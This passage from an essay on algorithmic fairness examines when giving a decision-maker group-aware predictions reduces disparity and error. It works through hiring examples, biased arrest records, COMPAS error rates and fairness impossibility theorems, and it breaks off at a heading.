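With unlimited records, automation in the example gives a disparity of 0 and a risk of 104 if the prediction is blind, and a disparity of 4 and a risk of 100 if it is aware. The manager's decisions have the same disparity and risk as automation when the advice is aware, but a disparity of 10 and a risk of 109 when it is blind.

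The second condition needs some care when beliefs are not normal. After many cases, a person with blind advice knows the overall average for file x almost exactly. For aware advice to beat blind advice, the gap he still expects once he knows that average, E[Δ(x) | μ̄(x)] under his prior, must exceed the true gap. In the example, the expected gap equals δ, but a person whose beliefs about the gap are tied to his beliefs about the level could learn something about the gap from a blind prediction.

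### Why the theorems hold

Both proofs rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Miller (2018) gives a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Roughly, if a person updates by Bayes' rule on more and more independent data, their best guess will converge to the truth, provided that different possible truths would produce different patterns of data, a condition statisticians call identifiability.

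The aware averages meet this requirement. If women average 62, the average of a growing number of women's scores approaches 62, which would not happen if the true value were different. The decision-maker's estimates for women and men therefore approach μ(x, 1) and μ(x, 0), and the difference between them approaches the true gap. Since he initially believed the gap was larger, his disparity shrinks.

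The blind average identifies only the midpoint between the two group averages. However many scores go into it, group averages of 65 and 55 give the same blind average as 62 and 58. The decision-maker ends up certain of the overall level but still relies on his prior for the gap between the groups. If he expects a gap of δ when the true gap is Δ, and a share p of the people with this file are women, his estimates are off by (1 − p)(δ − Δ) for women and by p(δ − Δ) in the opposite direction for men. The average squared error is p(1 − p)(δ − Δ)², which more data of the same kind will not reduce. With equal numbers of women and men and a belief that is 6 points too large, this error is 9, as in the example.

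The third condition is needed because Doob's theorem guarantees learning only for a set of possible truths to which the prior gives a total probability of 1, and the actual truth may lie outside that set. In the extreme case that Miller discusses, a person puts all his prior probability on a single value. The theorem still holds, but he learns the truth only if it is that value. For example, a manager who was certain that women average exactly 65 points and men exactly 55 would read the aware averages of 62 and 58 as a fluke, and no amount of data would change his decisions.

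Learning is much more reliable with less extreme priors. Miller notes that if the unknown is a finite list of numbers and the prior puts some probability on every region of possible values, learning can fail only on a set of values with zero total volume. In this model, the unknown is a list of averages, one for each combination of file and group. The theorem doesn't guarantee learning for any particular list of true averages, but normally distributed beliefs don't require that guarantee, because the weight w approaches 1 whatever the true averages are.

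### Where the manager's authority comes in

The theorems compare three kinds of decision by the same person, so they do not show that aware advice leads to a smaller disparity than automation. In the example, an automated blind rule has a disparity of 0 and a risk of 105, while the manager with aware advice has a disparity of 4.4 and a risk of 101.8. An employer who could replace the manager with the blind rule would again have to choose between lower disparity and lower risk, and one who cared only about equal treatment would use the rule.

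Gillis and colleagues assume that a person decides, and don't ask whether a machine or a combination of the two should. They mention that people may know things about a case that are missing from the data, and that institutions may want somebody to be accountable. They also note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI would have required people to keep authority over high-risk decisions. The model leaves out the possibility that people know more than the data show, because the manager knows nothing about an applicant beyond the file and sex.

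His prior still helps a little. With aware advice his risk is 101.76, slightly below the 102 of the automated aware prediction. Giving 7 percent of the weight to his own guess reduces the sampling noise from 2 to 1.71, and his exaggeration of the gap adds back only 0.05. This gain depends on his guesses being close enough to the truth, and it disappears as the number of records grows.

The theorems also don't show that the remaining disparity is fair. With unlimited data, it equals the true gap in outcomes, which Gillis and colleagues note may reflect past discrimination or features missing from the file. An institution could have good reasons to want a smaller disparity, or none. Aware advice corrects an exaggerated belief, but it also confirms whatever part of the belief is accurate. Because the theorems concern only beliefs, they guarantee nothing about a manager who would rate men lower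 even if he knew their true average.

The effect of better information also depends on the form of the decision. The manager reports an estimate, so a more accurate belief leads directly to a more accurate decision. Escudé and colleagues find that when firms use information to assign workers to tasks, better information about two equally skilled groups can widen the pay gap between them.

Suppose a firm can give a worker a routine job, which produces 50 whatever the worker's ability, or a skilled job, which produces 100 if the worker is able and 0 otherwise. It pays workers what it expects them to produce. Half the workers in each of two groups are able, but the firm believes the share is 45 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other. Without further information, it gives everyone the routine job and pays everyone 50, so its mistaken beliefs have no effect on pay.

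The firm then introduces a test that classifies 70 percent of workers correctly. A good result raises the firm's estimate for a worker from the first group to 66 percent, so that worker gets the skilled job and is paid 66. For a worker from the second group, the same result raises the estimate to only 37 percent, and the worker stays in the routine job. Average pay is now about 58 in the first group and still 50 in the second. The test moved the firm's beliefs about both groups closer to the truth, but the change for the second group was too small to alter any decision. A loan officer who can only approve or refuse an application faces a similar cutoff, so correcting some of the error in his beliefs may not narrow the gap in approvals.

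## When group information helps, harms or makes no difference

In the hiring example, women outscore men with the same file by 4 points, but the manager expects a gap of 10. Gender-aware advice helps him because his error is large. A manager with a more accurate belief can do better with a gender-blind prediction. Some managers would make the same decisions with either.

### How wrong the manager has to be

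Suppose only the manager's believed gap δ changes. The employer still has 100 past cases, and the manager still gives the prediction a weight w of 25/27. With blind advice, his disparity equals δ. With aware advice, it is (1 − w)δ + wΔ, which lies between his belief and the true gap Δ. Aware advice therefore reduces the disparity if he overestimates the gap, and increases it if he underestimates the gap but has its direction right.

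Subtracting the aware risk from the blind risk in the earlier formulas leaves

w(2 − w)(δ − Δ)²/4 − w²σ²/n.

The first term is what aware advice gains by correcting his belief about the gap. The second is what it loses because each average rests on 50 scores instead of 100. An error about the overall level drops out, since both kinds of advice correct it equally. Aware advice is the more accurate only if

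|δ − Δ| > (2σ/√n) × √(w/(2 − w)) = 2 × √(25/29) ≈ 1.86.

With a true gap of 4, the cases divide at 2.14, 4 and 5.86:

| Believed gap | Example | Disparity, blind | Disparity, aware | Risk, blind | Risk, aware | Effect of including sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5.86 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 109.9 | 101.8 | Smaller disparity, more accurate |
| 4 to 5.86 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 101.1 | 101.7 | Smaller disparity, less accurate |
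| 2.14 to 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 101.1 | 101.7 | Larger disparity, less accurate |
| 0 to 2.14 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 104.9 | 101.7 | Larger disparity, more accurate |
| Below 0 | −3 | −3 | 3.5 | 113.1 | 101.8 | Disparity changes direction, more accurate |

The reversal holds only in the first row. In the third row, leaving sex out reduces the disparity and improves accuracy. In the fourth row, the manager believes there is little or no gap, and the usual trade-off from automation applies.

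The two middle rows exist because the records are noisy. The gap in 100 records is typically off by 2 points, so a manager whose belief is off by only 1 point has a better estimate than the records provide. With 1,000 records the margin shrinks from 1.86 to 0.63, and with 10 it grows to 3.9. Including sex raises the risk by at most 0.86, when the belief is exactly right, but lowers it by 8.1 when the manager expects a gap of 10. A designer who cares mainly about accuracy and knows nothing about the manager's beliefs therefore has a reason to include sex. The choice is harder for a designer who cares mainly about disparity, because the better option changes when the manager's belief crosses the true gap, which the designer can only estimate from the same noisy records.

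In the last row, the manager believes that men outscore women by 3 points. With blind advice he rates a woman 3 points below a man with the same file, and with aware advice about 3.5 points above. Aware advice is worse if measured by the size of the disparity, which is slightly larger. But women actually score higher, and blind advice leaves in place the manager's false belief, which counts against them. Anyone who leaves sex out of the advice to protect women should want to know whether the manager holds such a belief.

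### Managers who do not learn

A second manager knows that the true gap is 4 points, but he would rather not hire men and takes 6 points off every man's estimate. With blind advice his disparity is 10, the same as that of the manager who expects a gap of 10. Aware advice leaves it at 10, because he had no mistaken belief to correct. His risk rises from 118.9 with blind advice to 119.7 with aware advice.

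Belief and prejudice can also offset each other. Suppose a manager expects women to lead by 10 points but takes 6 points off every woman's estimate because he dislikes working with them. With blind advice, he rates women 4 points above men, so he looks like someone who judges both groups accurately. Aware advice corrects the belief but not the prejudice, and he then rates women 1.6 points below men.

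It is hard to find settings where discrimination can come only from taste or only from beliefs about a group. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) describes a study by the economist Tom Lane of audience votes in the television show Big Brother. Viewers gain nothing material from the result, so Lane reasoned that any discrimination must come from taste. He found strong evidence of discrimination against women in the German, Italian and British versions of the show and none in the Australian and Brazilian ones. However, viewers may still have guessed which contestants would be more entertaining, so the study does not fully separate taste from beliefs.

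Competition might correct a prejudice when data cannot, although courts and child protection agencies do not face competitive pressure. Gary Becker, who first set out the theory of taste-based discrimination, predicted that prejudiced employers would lose ground to competitors because they pass over good workers. Lu and Mungan cite a study in which firms that discriminated were more than twice as likely to go out of business, although its author warned that discrimination may not have been the cause.

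A dogmatic manager does not want to treat anyone worse, but he is too sure of his beliefs to revise them. In the model, a manager needs 2σ²/τ² past cases to move halfway from his prior to the truth. That is 8 cases when τ = 5, 200 when τ = 1 and 20,000 when τ = 0.1. When τ = 0 he never moves, so a manager who expects 65 for one group and 55 for the other has a disparity of 10 and a risk of 109 whether he gets aware advice, blind advice or no advice.

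Suppose instead that the manager is sure only that women lead by 10 points and has an open mind about the overall level. When a woman applies, he sees the women's average of 62 and revises his view of the level to fit it. When a man applies, he sees the men's average of 58 and does the same, so his disparity falls to about 4. He does worse if he sees both averages together, because he can't fit them to a gap of 10. He treats the conflict as noise and goes back to 65 and 55.

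An employer who saw only the decisions could not tell the dogmatic manager from the prejudiced one. A later version of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, which Gillis presented in 2025, models preferences as well as beliefs because the effect of group information depends on both.

### Records that are wrong about one group

So far the records have been noisy but unbiased. Now suppose, as in the earlier marking example, that women and men both truly average 62, but examiners have marked men 4 points too low, so the records show averages of 62 for women and 58 for men. One manager correctly expects 62 from both groups. Another expects 65 from women and 55 from men. Both assume the records are unbiased.

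| Manager expects | Advice | Disparity | Risk judged by the records | Risk judged by true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 and 62 | Blind | 0 | 104.9 | 104.3 |
| 62 and 62 | Aware | 3.7 | 101.8 | 108.6 |
| 65 and 55 | Blind | 10 | 109.9 | 129.9 |
| 65 and 55 | Aware | 4.4 | 101.8 | 110.7 |

Aware advice leads the first manager to believe in a gap that doesn't exist. His employer, who has only the records, would see his risk fall by about 3 points when it has risen by about 4. The second manager gains from aware advice even though the records are biased, because they overstate the gap by 4 points and he overstates it by 10. Before leaving group information out of the advice because the data are biased, the designer therefore has to ask whether the reader is more biased than the data.

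Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain why measured accuracy misleads here. They consider a model trained to predict a recorded outcome Y′ that stands in for the true outcome Y. Adding a feature Z to the existing features X changes the squared error about the truth by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)],

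where Ŷ is the prediction that uses Z. The first two terms together measure how much Z helps to predict the record, and they count against it. The last measures how far the prediction moves with the truth among people who are alike in X, and it counts in Z's favour.

If Z is sex, the groups are of equal size and records are plentiful, the formula reduces to r²/4 − rt/2, where r is the recorded gap and t is the true gap. When the recorded gap is positive, including sex improves a prediction of the truth only if the true gap is more than half as large. For example, if the recorded gap is 4 points, including sex helps when the true gap is 3 but hurts when it is 1. If we judge the prediction by the records instead, we replace t with r and get −r²/4. This is never positive, so with enough data a test against biased records will always favour including the group.

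Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a more cautious rule that doesn't require knowing the size of the true gap. Under this rule, a designer should drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

In their main example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record there, so if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably offended less than the other. But he is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly raise his predicted chance of rearrest, and anyone who reads the score as a chance of reoffending will be misled.

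To see how much this could matter, they took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and trained two models to predict rearrest. Both used age and past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody records actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted offending better whenever people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulations don't show which assumption is true, but they do show that the choice of whether to include location depends on a fact about policing that is missing from the data.

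### Bias that enters before the courtroom

Some tools that predict rearrest are presented as objective because they leave out race. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), evaluators have declared many of them objective because two people with the same age, sex and arrest record get the same prediction. There is no disparity between those two predictions, but that equality is only as meaningful as the arrest records used to make them.

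Recent evidence suggests that an arrest does not mean the same thing in every group. *Arrested but Not Prosecuted*, a 2026 preprint, reports that in nearly every California county, arrests of Black and Hispanic people are less likely to go to court than arrests of white people. The most plausible explanation, it argues, is that police arrest Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence and prosecutors then decline the cases. If so, a tool trained on arrests would overstate the gap in offending. The disparity also varied greatly between counties but barely changed between successive district attorneys in the same county, so a correction that works in one county could be badly wrong in another.

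Part of a recorded gap between groups may be real while part comes from policing, and which part is larger matters for the choice of inputs. In Harris County, Texas, RAND's *Charging, Pretrial Detention, and Case Disposition Decisions* traced most of the overrepresentation of Black people among those incarcerated to differences in charging, with further disparities at each later stage. But Black people were also more likely to be charged with crimes that victims or witnesses nearly always report, where police have less choice about whom to pursue.

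Lu and Mungan show that biased policing can affect data on convictions and sentences as well as arrests, even though prosecutors and judges filter out weak cases, and even if everyone in the courthouse is blind to race. In their model, a defendant weighs a plea offer against the chance of acquittal and a clean record. People who expect the police to charge them again soon value a clean record less, because they are likely to lose it anyway, so they will accept a worse offer.

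Suppose half of trials end in conviction, a conviction brings 12 months in prison, and having a criminal record is as bad as 4 months in prison in each of two periods. A defendant with a 20 percent chance of facing charges in the next period will accept a plea deal of up to 2.2 months, while one with a 40 percent chance will accept up to 2.4 months for the same conduct and evidence. The difference is small with these made-up numbers, and the model assumes that the prosecutor gets each defendant to take the longest sentence they would accept. But any such difference goes into the sentencing records, and a blind algorithm trained on them cannot remove it.

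Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased arrest data also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost when an algorithm is made fairer. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as white defendants to be classed as high risk. In the predictions of a standard model trained on those data, the ratio was 2.66. When the researchers required the model to class similar shares of each group as high risk, measured accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black defendants and 4.5 percent for others. But accuracy was measured against rearrest, which they argue is a poor guide to crime.

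The point is a good reason to distrust the 31 percent figure, but it doesn't supply a better one. By Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own count, the constrained model also raised the number of Black defendants wrongly classed as high risk from 107 to 250. These people were not rearrested, so an excess of arrests can't explain those errors. The constraint also applied to the model's results, which is different from leaving race out of its inputs.

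When nobody can observe the true outcomes, a designer can still test how much bias in the data would change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, propose repeating the analysis under different assumed error rates for each group's arrest records. On two criminal justice datasets, even small biases cast doubt on findings about whether a tool was fair.

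### Biased files

The opposite remedy applies when the outcome is sound but the features are biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of students from one group who get better college grades than their letters of recommendation would suggest. An algorithm can detect this and adjust only if it has access to race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) likewise recommends taking account of group membership when a feature means different things in different groups.

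This could explain the true gap in the hiring example. Suppose referees rate women a point lower than equally able men. A woman with the same rating as a man is then more able than he is, and she will score higher on the test. A disparity of 4 points in her favour would only correct the referees' bias, and a disparity of zero would carry that bias into the decision. The training data would look the same if examiners had marked men down instead. In both cases, women outscore men with identical files, so the designer needs other evidence to tell whether the files or the scores are wrong.

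### What the manager thinks the number means

The manager in the base model knows exactly what his prediction averages over. Suppose instead that he receives the blind average of 60 but assumes the software has already accounted for the applicant's sex. He then treats 60 as the women's average when a woman applies and as the men's average when a man applies. His disparity is 0.7 and his risk 103.5, compared with 10 and 109.9 if he had understood the number correctly.

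The opposite mistake, believing that aware advice is blind, is much worse. He adds the gap he believes exists between women and men to the gap already in the advice. His estimates average about 66.9 for women and 53.1 for men, which gives a disparity of 13.7 and a risk of 125.3.

So a manager who exaggerates the gap treats people more equally if he doesn't know that the prediction ignores sex. An employer could hardly rely on this, because the effect lasts only until the manager finds out, and in American lending the rule against using sex is public.

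Proxies create a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier example with part-time work and unlimited data, 80 percent of part-timers and 20 percent of full-timers are women, and the blind algorithm predicts 61.2 for part-timers and 58.8 for full-timers. If part-time work is removed from the algorithm, it predicts 60 for everyone, and the manager who expects 65 and 55 still has a disparity of 10 and has a risk of 109.

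If the proxy stays in and the manager knows these shares, he can learn from it. He expected part-timers to average 63, so he sees 61.2 as a shortfall and, since most part-timers are women, attributes most of it to them. His disparity falls to 8.4 and his risk to 103.1. But if he assumes that every prediction mixes women and men equally, he adds his full 10 points to a number that already partly reflects sex. The disparity stays at 10 and the risk rises to 114.8. Whether removing the proxy is better therefore depends on how well the manager understands it.

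### Hiding the group from the person

All these difficulties arise because the manager knows who is a woman. If he works from a file that hides sex, he must give the same estimate to a woman and a man whose files match. With blind advice, his disparity is 0 and his risk 104.9, whatever gap he believes in, as long as he is right about the overall level. Masking also works on the prejudiced manager and the dogmatic one, whom aware advice could not sway. The choice of prediction then has much the same effects as under automation. An aware prediction would bring back a disparity of about 4 points, because it would differ between women and men.

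California is trying to hide race from prosecutors when they decide whether to charge someone. The Computational Policy Lab, a research group based at Harvard, built an algorithm that removes race-related information from written accounts of cases, and tested it in the district attorneys' offices of San Francisco and Yolo County. The lab found that the algorithm hides race almost as well as is theoretically possible, though the facts of a case may still contain hints. A state law passed in 2022 required prosecutors across California to make race-blind charging decisions from January 2025. The law exempts homicide, hate crimes, domestic violence and sex crimes, according to GovTech.

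The rollout has been uneven. San Francisco's district attorney said in 2025 that her office needed about $1.4 million for software and staff before it could start, Law360 reported. In August 2026 the state approved a claim by Sacramento and the counties of Santa Clara and Sutter (Commission on State Mandates, *Race-Blind Charging*, 2026). Local governments use such claims to seek repayment for duties the state imposes on them.

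There is still little evidence on the effects of the redaction. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2024) describes a registered randomised trial to test whether it reduces bias in charging and whether it has unintended effects, such as changing charging rates for everyone.

Masking may do harm by also stopping people who would have used the information well. *Justice without Sight*, a critique of the California law, cites Hannah Shaffer's research on 336,000 cases in North Carolina, from which she argues that some prosecutors consciously use their discretion to reduce racial disparities. In the hiring example, suppose again that referees undersell women, so that women score 4 points higher than men with the same file. A manager who knows this and can see who is a woman can allow for it even with blind advice, and his risk is about 101. If he can't see who is a woman, he has to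 give women and men with the same file the same estimate, and his risk is about 105.

California prosecutors have been found to drop more cases against Black and Hispanic people, so the effect of masking there is uncertain. If they drop these cases because the evidence is weak, they can still do so from a redacted file. If some prosecutors are deliberately making up for biased arrests, masking will end that, and charges against Black and Hispanic people could rise.

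### Questions to settle before choosing

- Can the decision-maker tell which group a person belongs to, from an interview, a name or the facts of the case? If not, beliefs about the groups matter little, and the designer faces roughly the choice that automation presents.
- Is the recorded outcome the one that matters? If it only stands in for that outcome, is more than half of the recorded gap real? And if the files are biased instead, in which direction?
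- What gap does the decision-maker expect? The employer can give managers blind advice on matched files that differ only in a woman's or a man's name. In the model, the disparity they produce is the believed gap plus any prejudice.
- Does that disparity change when some of the managers get aware advice instead? The part that moves was belief. Whatever remains beyond the recorded gap is prejudice, dogma or a misunderstanding of the number, and more data will not remove the first two.
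- Do the managers know what the prediction includes, and which proxies are in it?
- How many past cases are there in each group? With few, a roughly correct belief may be better than the recorded gap.
- What disparity does the institution want? Even with perfect records and a manager who learns from them, aware advice leads to the true gap. An institution that wants zero has to hide the group, limit the manager's discretion or find a manager who believes in no gap at all.

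## Equal error rates and the informed decision-maker

The trade-off between accuracy and disparity can reverse when a person makes the decision, but the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is harder to remove. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another and predictions are imperfect, no score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates. An algorithm with equal error rates then gives a well-informed user a reason to treat the same prediction differently depending on the group.

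### The COMPAS figures

COMPAS rates each defendant's risk from 1 to 10. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that judges in nine US states received risk scores of this kind at sentencing. The reporters obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as high risk. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these figures:

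| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues based their charge of racial bias on the two middle rows. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignore the difference in base rates. It based its defence on the last row, where the groups' figures are close.

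*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It affects the first and last rows but has little effect on the error rates in the middle rows.

### Why the two conditions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four numbers in each column are tied together. Let p be the base rate and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the algorithm flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Then

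FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In Broward County, the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the FPR for Black defendants would therefore have been about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders.

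The formula implies that some error rates must differ between groups, but it doesn't determine which ones. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS could have had the same FPR for Black and white defendants while keeping PPV equal, but only by missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. With COMPAS's actual error rates, if a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

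Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that can take many values. Suppose that people who will not reoffend have the same average score a in both groups, and people who will reoffend have the same average score b. If the scores are also calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)a + pb = p, which gives p = a/(1 + a − b).

Both groups have the same a and b, so they must have the same p unless a = 0 and b = 1, where the formula divides zero by zero and the prediction is perfect. These two cases, equal base rates and perfect prediction, are the ones in which Kleinberg and colleagues found no conflict. Their condition compares only average scores, so the stricter requirement of equal error rates leads to the same conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof by Stewart and colleagues that the conflict persists under a weaker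 form of calibration.

Agencies that accept small differences between groups have more models to choose from. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that a large set of models can meet, within small margins, criteria that are incompatible when they must hold exactly. Chouldechova likewise found that allowing a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible.

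### A user who can see the group

These results concern the prediction alone. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, add a person who sees both the prediction and the group, then chooses an action. The person's payoff depends only on the action and the true outcome, so the person has no wish to favour either group. Morgan and Pass define two kinds of fairness:

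- Fair treatment is their name for equal error rates with a small margin ε: the probabilities that should match may differ between groups by a factor of at most e^ε.
- Rational fairness means that a user can ignore the group at almost no loss, whatever the user's goal. For every finite set of actions and every payoff, the best strategy earns at most e^ε times as much as some strategy that ignores the group.

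They prove that when the outcome is yes or no, an algorithm can have both properties only if the base rates are nearly equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

Suppose 56 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B will reoffend. Morgan and Pass give these base rates for Black and white defendants, though ProPublica's own counts imply 51 and 39 percent. Suppose also that in both groups, an algorithm flags 70 percent of the people who will reoffend and 30 percent of those who will not.

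In group A, 560 of 1,000 people will reoffend. The algorithm flags 392 of them and 132 of the other 440, so a flagged person's risk of reoffending is 392/524, or about 75%. In group B, 420 of 1,000 people will reoffend. The algorithm flags 294 of them and 174 of the other 580, so a flagged person's risk is 294/468, or about 63%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 56% | 42% |
| Risk if flagged | 74.8% | 62.8% |
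| Risk if not flagged | 35.3% | 23.7% |

A judge who detains anyone with a risk above 70 percent will detain flagged people from group A and release flagged people from group B. Her decisions have unequal error rates even though the algorithm's are equal, because she detains 30 percent of the people in group A who would not have reoffended and none of those in group B. If the base rates were 51 percent in group A and 39 percent in group B, flagged people would have risks of about 71 and 60 percent, and she would make the same decisions.

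Bayes' rule explains why. A flag multiplies the odds of reoffending by 0.70/0.30, or 7/3. Equal error rates make this multiplier the same for both groups, so groups that start with different odds end with different odds. Only a perfect prediction avoids this, because it leaves no uncertainty for the base rate to affect.

To prove the theorem, Morgan and Pass use a choice between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one with a payoff of 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safe payoff in the example is 0.686. For flagged people, the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.748 in group A and 0.628 in group B, so the best strategy is to take the risk only in group A. A user who takes the same action in both groups loses about 8 percent of the best payoff in one of them. The fairest good strategy is to choose between the actions by coin toss for everyone, which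 limits the loss to about 4 percent in each group.

The theorem also applies when the conditions are only approximately met. With base rates of 56 and 42 percent and imperfect data, no algorithm can both keep the groups' error rates within 7 percent of each other and guarantee that no user loses more than about 1.4 percent by ignoring group membership.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that suits every possible user, whatever the user's goal, but a particular court may have users for whom there is no conflict. In the example, a judge with a threshold of 50 percent would detain everyone with a flag and release everyone without one, so her decisions would have the same equal error rates as the algorithm. A defendant's group would affect her decision only if her threshold were between 23.7 and 35.3 percent or between 62.8 and 74.8 percent.

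### Unequal treatment without a mistake

Better information reduced the hiring manager's disparity because he had exaggerated the gap between women and men. The judge already knows the base rates, understands the algorithm and applies the same threshold to everyone, so more data on the groups would not change her beliefs.

Mistaken beliefs about base rates can widen the difference between the risks a judge infers for the two groups. A judge who thought the base rates were 65 and 35 percent would take a flag to mean a risk of 81 percent in group A and 56 percent in group B, a difference of 25 points instead of 12. Correcting these estimates would take a score that gave the true risks of 74.8 and 62.8 percent, which an equal-error flag does not provide.

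Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, suggest why people might object to either kind of inequality. Under certain conditions, equal error rates mean that nobody would rather belong to the other group before the algorithm classifies them. If the resulting flag is calibrated, nobody would rather belong to the other group afterwards. In the example, a flagged member of group A has good reason to wish the judge saw them as a member of group B.

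The judge's reasoning depends on accurate base rates, and arrest records may misstate how the groups differ in offending. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, which means many people who reoffend are never recorded as reoffenders.

### Forbidding the use of the group

A court could tell the judge to ignore a defendant's group, or hide it from her, as California tries to do with race in charging decisions. If she complies, error rates stay equal, because any rule that uses only the flag keeps them equal. But the flag may then become useless to her. If the two groups are the same size, a flagged person has an average risk of 69.2 percent, just under her threshold, so she would release everyone. With a threshold of 65 percent, she would detain every flagged person, including those from group B, whose risk is 62.8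 percent.

A ban on using group membership is also hard to enforce if the decision-maker can still see it, because she can better achieve her own goals by breaking the ban. Rational employers have the same incentive in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2018). If a college admits everyone who scores above the same exam cutoff and one group has a lower average ability, employers will demand higher college grades from that group's graduates.

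The case for a ban is stronger when people's behaviour responds to the rule. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) argues that decision-makers who want to reduce crime should then commit to ignoring the group, provided that the evidence depends on what people did and not on their group. Suppose the flag concerned tax evasion and an official used the judge's 70 percent rule to decide whom to penalise. Evading tax would raise the chance of a penalty from 30 to 70 percent in group A. In group B the chance would be zero whether or not people evaded tax, so the rule would deter no one in that group. An official who penalised every flagged person would deter both groups equally.

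Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, also let the institution choose the size of the penalty. The institution first equalises error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate. The conflict with calibration disappears because the base rates are equal. But two people with the same flag may face different penalties because of their group, which many people would find harder to accept than unequal error rates.

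### Giving calibrated scores instead

The algorithm could tell the judge each person's actual risk, which is 74.8 or 35.3 percent in group A and 62.8 or 23.7 percent in group B. She would then have no reason to consider the person's group, and Morgan and Pass prove that calibration always has this effect. Forbidding her to consider the group would also change nothing, as *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows for rational users of a score that is already the best estimate with or without the group.

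Yet with a 70 percent threshold, she would detain the same people as before. The only difference is that the algorithm now distinguishes between the groups for her. We can therefore infer little from rational fairness about who ends up in jail.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) offers a better solution when the designer knows the user's threshold. It requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because they apply both conditions to the same output. Both conditions can be met if, in each group, the people above the threshold have an average risk at least as high as the threshold and those below it have a lower average risk.

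In the example, the four calibrated scores meet this test at thresholds above 35.3 percent and up to 62.8 percent. At 70 percent they fail, because flagged people in group B are not risky enough. To pass at 70 percent, the algorithm would have to flag reoffenders at least 3.2 times as often as other people, compared with 2.3 times now. More informative data can make this possible, which is a reason to be wary of removing inputs for the sake of fairness.

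Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the real COMPAS scores for a threshold of 54 percent and eliminated the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. In a simulated lending test, the most accurate score approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. The adjusted score approved 72.7 percent of both groups, at a slightly higher loss to the lender. A score that left out sensitive features approved fewer creditworthy people in both groups, 60.3 and 51.8 percent, and cost the lender more than either of the other scores.

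The method partly randomises the scores, which makes them less accurate, and the average risk of people above the threshold still differs between groups. The designer also has to know the threshold at least roughly, and judges may not all use the same one.

Officials who replace a score with a label can lose the benefits of calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that dividing even perfectly calibrated scores into "high" and "low" generally produces labels that mean different things in different groups. Suppose "high" covers scores of 60 and 90 percent. If most high scores are 90 in one group and 60 in the other, a user who sees only the label once again has a reason to consider the group.

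*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the fairness condition according to the use. It favours equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads with one threshold. This advice is sensible when the prediction is itself the decision. But when a judge decides, an algorithm with equal false-positive rates produces detention decisions with equal false-positive rates only if she follows it equally for both groups.

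### Doubts about real users

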